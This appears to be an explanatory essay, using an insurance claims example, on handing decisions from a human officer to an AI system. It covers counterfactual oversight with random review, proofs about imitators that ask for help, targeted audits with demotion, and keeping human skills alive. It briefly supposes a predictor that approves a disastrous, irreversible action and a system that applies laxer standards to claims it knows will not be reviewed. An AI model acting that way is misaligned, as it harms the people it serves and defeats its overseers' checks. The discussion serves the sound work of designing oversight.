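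Suppose a learned reviewer did as well on insurance claims as the classifier did on Anthropic's real cases, and the system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The reviewer would stop about 41 mistakes and four good decisions. The officer could then study 45 claims a week instead of skimming 1,000, and since more than nine in ten would be real mistakes, she would have little reason to stop expecting mistakes. About nine mistakes would still go through. If the system and the reviewer had both learned from her old decisions, those nine would probably include kinds she never noticed herself, and she could find them only by looking at claims that neither model had flagged.

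### Consulting a person on a random few

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to keep a person's judgement in every decision while using very little of the person's time. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the procedure. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults the person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. The person's real answer can arrive days later, because it is used to improve future predictions.

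At a review rate of 0.001%, the claims officer would see one claim every two years, so the insurer would want a much higher rate, such as 2%, or 20 claims a week. Christiano argues that the rate should never fall to zero, because the system needs fresh examples of the person's judgement and because someone who rarely steps in may forget what the job is.

The main attraction for the insurer is that the officer could spend half an hour on each of the 20 claims instead of 2.4 minutes. She could phone the airline, ask for hospital records and return to a difficult case the next day. The system would learn to predict these careful decisions, which should be closer to the truth than hurried ones. This reduces the gap between approval and quality, which is a problem for Ou's gateway, but it doesn't help with forgeries she couldn't detect even in half an hour.

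Christiano also proposes recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether a machine or a person working at normal speed better predicts their conclusions. To help decide on the handover, the insurer could compare the officer's 2.4-minute decisions and the system's decisions with the results of careful investigation. If the system comes closer, the case for keeping her quick veto is much weaker.

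Cases for review must be chosen at random, after the system has decided. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the system can't predict which cases a person will examine, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the rest. The system then can't apply one standard to reviewed claims and another to unreviewed ones. The insurer would lose this protection if its software filled in the "sent for review" field before the system decided.

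Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed about how such a system would behave in a situation unlike any it has seen. According to Christiano's description of Yudkowsky's objection in a comment on Arbital, a model trained to predict a person might learn to predict that she approves of whatever action best serves some goal, but get the goal slightly wrong. Its predictions could match all of her past decisions, but a new opportunity could then arise where the action that best serves the wrong goal is disastrous and irreversible, such as killing the people the system serves.

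Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they don't generally endorse actions that kill them. For him, the question is how hard it would be for the system to notice that its prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same page, thought the answer depends on how the system chooses. Christiano's optimism seems right if the system picks actions much as a person would. But if it searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, it is likely to find one that the predictor badly overrates. For example, suppose the predictor badly overrates one unusual action in 1,000. A system that sticks to what the officer commonly does will rarely come across one, while a system that searches 10,000 unusual actions will find about ten and choose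 one of them because its score is so high.

Carey's point seems the most useful for deciding how much to hand over. A claims system that can only pay or refuse has few options to search, so errors of this kind would be limited. A system that can write any letter or negotiate any settlement has far more room to find an action that the predictor rates highly but that would horrify the officer. Consulting the officer at random corrects recurring mistakes, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous decision.

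### Proofs about systems that ask

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) try to prove that a system imitating a person, called the demonstrator, can ask less and less often without becoming dangerous, even in a world that never resets.

The imitator keeps many possible models of the demonstrator and weights each one by how well it has predicted her choices so far. It uses only the most plausible models to decide whether to act. The probability that it takes an action without asking her is the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to that action. It asks her with whatever probability is left over.

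Suppose three plausible models of the officer predict a 95%, a 90% and an 80% chance that she pays a claim. The system pays with a probability of 80%, the lowest of the three. The models' chances that she refuses are 5%, 10% and 20%, so the system refuses with a probability of 5%, again the lowest. It asks her the remaining 15% of the time. As evidence builds up and the surviving models come to agree, it asks her less often.

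Cohen and colleagues prove that if *θ* is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of *θ*³ over all time is no more than

*A* × (24/*w* + 12) / *α*³

*A* is the number of possible actions, *w* is the weight the system gives the true model at the start, and *α* sets how implausible a model must be before the system ignores it. Because the sum is finite, the questions must eventually become rare. The paper also proves that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the officer in charge, such as a terrible decision, remains unlikely with the system in charge.

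The bound is far too loose to plan with. With two actions, a starting weight of 0.01 and an *α* of 0.0001, it comes to about 5 × 10¹⁵. Each claim on which the system is certain to ask adds 1 to the sum, so at 52,000 claims a year the system could ask about every claim for 90 billion years without exceeding the bound. The method did much better than the bound in a toy simulation, where an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. Only about three-eighths of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on roughly 4% of the steps that did.

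The proofs assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among those the system considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Someone also has to choose *α* well without knowing *w*. The result about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the system or the person chose it. That assumption would fail if fraudsters sent in more forgeries once they knew that a machine was deciding. Like any clone, the system also copies the officer's mistakes. Training never ends, so there is no point at which the officer hands over to the system, though it gradually queries her less often.

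*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a system that tries to do better than its adviser. The system has to avoid what Kosoy calls traps, situations that permanently destroy future reward. For example, suppose one button gives a point every time and another ends all reward for good. A system that doesn't know which is which can't learn safely by trial and error, because a single wrong press would end the reward permanently. In Kosoy's method, the system acts alone only if the adviser might take the same action under every explanation that is still plausible. Otherwise it lets the adviser act and learns from watching.

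Kosoy proves limits on the total loss from learning and on the number of decisions the system hands over to its adviser. If the period that matters becomes 16 times longer, the limit on total loss grows eightfold and the limit on delegated decisions doubles. The limit on the average loss per decision therefore halves, and the limit on the adviser's share of decisions falls to an eighth of its previous value.

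This adviser only has to take the best action with at least some small probability in every situation, but she must never enter a trap. An ordinary claims officer might meet the first requirement but not the second, because almost anyone will send medical records to the wrong address at some point in a long career. The proof also assumes that the possible situations, actions and explanations are limited in number, and that one of the explanations is true. Both proofs are most useful to the insurer as guides to design. They support building a system that asks when plausible accounts of the officer disagree, and that is especially unlikely to do anything she has never been known to do.

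### Handing over some decisions and keeping others

The manager doesn't have to treat all claims alike. Ignoring the good decisions that the officer would wrongly stop, her review of a decision is worth

*e* × *s* × *h*

where *e* is the system's error rate for that kind of claim, *s* is her catch rate and *h* is the harm from one error. Suppose her time costs €30 an hour. If the system gets 0.5% of suitcase claims wrong, she catches 60% of those errors and each costs €100, a review prevents €0.30 of harm on average. At 2.4 minutes it costs €1.20, so the insurer would do better to spend her time elsewhere. If the system gets 5% of medical bills wrong, she catches 40% and each error costs €1,500, a 12-minute review prevents €30 of harm and costs €6.

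The calculation needs measured values of *e* and *s*, which the veto rate alone can't supply. It also works badly for harms that money can't repair. Suppose travellers in hospital need their insurer's agreement before an emergency operation, and the system wrongly refuses about one of them a month. An audit of 2% of these decisions would find one wrong refusal about every four years, too late to help that patient.

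Refusals of this kind should stay in approval mode, because a wrong refusal could kill the patient. Waiting can do harm too, so the insurer could let the system agree to an operation at once but require a person's consent before it refuses one. If the system agrees wrongly, the insurer loses money.

Consent is worth little if the person just clicks "yes". In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the speaker proposes that AI systems should ask before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone, and should make sure the person understands the reasons, costs and benefits. The system might have to teach the person the background and even quiz them. The speaker expects strong pressure to drop such a rule because it slows everything down. The insurer could resist that pressure more easily if it applied the rule to a handful of decisions a week instead of 1,000.

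A partial handover also changes the officer's job. Once the system decides the suitcase claims alone, she reviews only the difficult files, so she may need more than 2.4 minutes for each. Her old catch rate no longer applies, because it included many easy cases.

### Auditing after the handover

Suppose the insurer removes the veto for most claims and has an auditor investigate a random 2% of the system's decisions. At 1,000 claims a week, that is 20 audits a week, so reaching 300 takes 15 weeks. If none of the 300 decisions is wrong, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, provided the auditor would have recognised every mistake. By then the system has decided 15,000 claims, and an error rate just under 1% would mean almost 150 wrong decisions. The insurer could reach 300 audits in six weeks by starting at 5%, then drop to 2% if the results are good.

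The auditor should decide each claim before seeing what the system did, because the system's answer could influence the auditor just as it influences the officer. Twenty audits at half an hour each take ten hours a week, a quarter of the time the officer used to spend skimming all 1,000 claims.

Auditing a uniform 2% of claims is a poor choice if some claims matter more. If 100 of the 1,000 weekly claims are medical, the auditor would see two of them a week and need almost three years to reach 300. Auditing 20% of the medical claims and 1% of the others would take 29 audits a week and give 300 medical cases in 15 weeks. To estimate the overall error rate, the insurer would weight the error rate for each kind of claim by that kind's share of all claims. Every kind needs some chance of selection, even those on which the system seems perfect, or the insurer will repeat the mistake that Ou found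 in the gateway.

The audits can also trigger demotion. Suppose the system goes back to approval mode if the auditor finds three or more mistakes in the 80 audits done over four weeks at the 2% rate. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chance of demotion in the next four weeks is about 77%. If the error rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% in any four weeks but 46% over a year. A stricter rule would catch a real decline sooner but cause more false alarms. A single serious mistake, such as a wrongly refused operation, should also trigger demotion.

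Demotion to approval mode protects claimants only if somebody is available to review the claims. If the officer has moved to another department, 1,000 claims a week will pile up, and the manager will be tempted to let the system decide alone again before anyone has found the fault.

### Keeping people able to take over

Even an officer who is still available may have lost some of her skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where operators who had once run a process by hand now watched a computer do it. She pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge also feared that automated plants were relying on skills operators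 had gained by running them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who start out using AI agents and never learn to do the work themselves.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by researchers in Poland of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced software that points out possible growths. Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it.

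The fall may not mean that the doctors had lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures, such as adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. But the margin of error allows for a true fall to about 23%, so the trial is weak evidence that no skill was lost. Each doctor also kept doing the whole procedure by hand, which is far more practice than a claims officer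 gets after a handover.

Some industries require regular practice without waiting for proof that it is needed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes American rules that require a nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

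An employer may have good financial reasons to let such skills fade. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation uses an automatic checker alongside people and chooses how much to spend on keeping the people in practice. With the best checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, it detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% after a failure. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show how improving ordinary performance can leave an organisation worse prepared for a breakdown.

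Promising to retrain people later doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation then has to start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs, or it will fall short before the training helps.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving people some tasks that a machine could do more efficiently, to maintain their skills, and asking them to write down the reasons for their judgements. Bainbridge also warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An insurer that plants errors should therefore tell its officers that it does so, and show them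 afterwards which errors were planted.

The insurer could have the officer do the random audits herself. She would decide each claim without seeing the system's answer, so the audits would give her practice and provide new decisions for the system to learn from. She would still have her blind spots, so a second auditor should repeat some of the audits. But twenty claims a week is only 2% of what she used to decide, and nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain her skill. The insurer could test this by giving her old claims with known answers every few months, with the system switched off. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.
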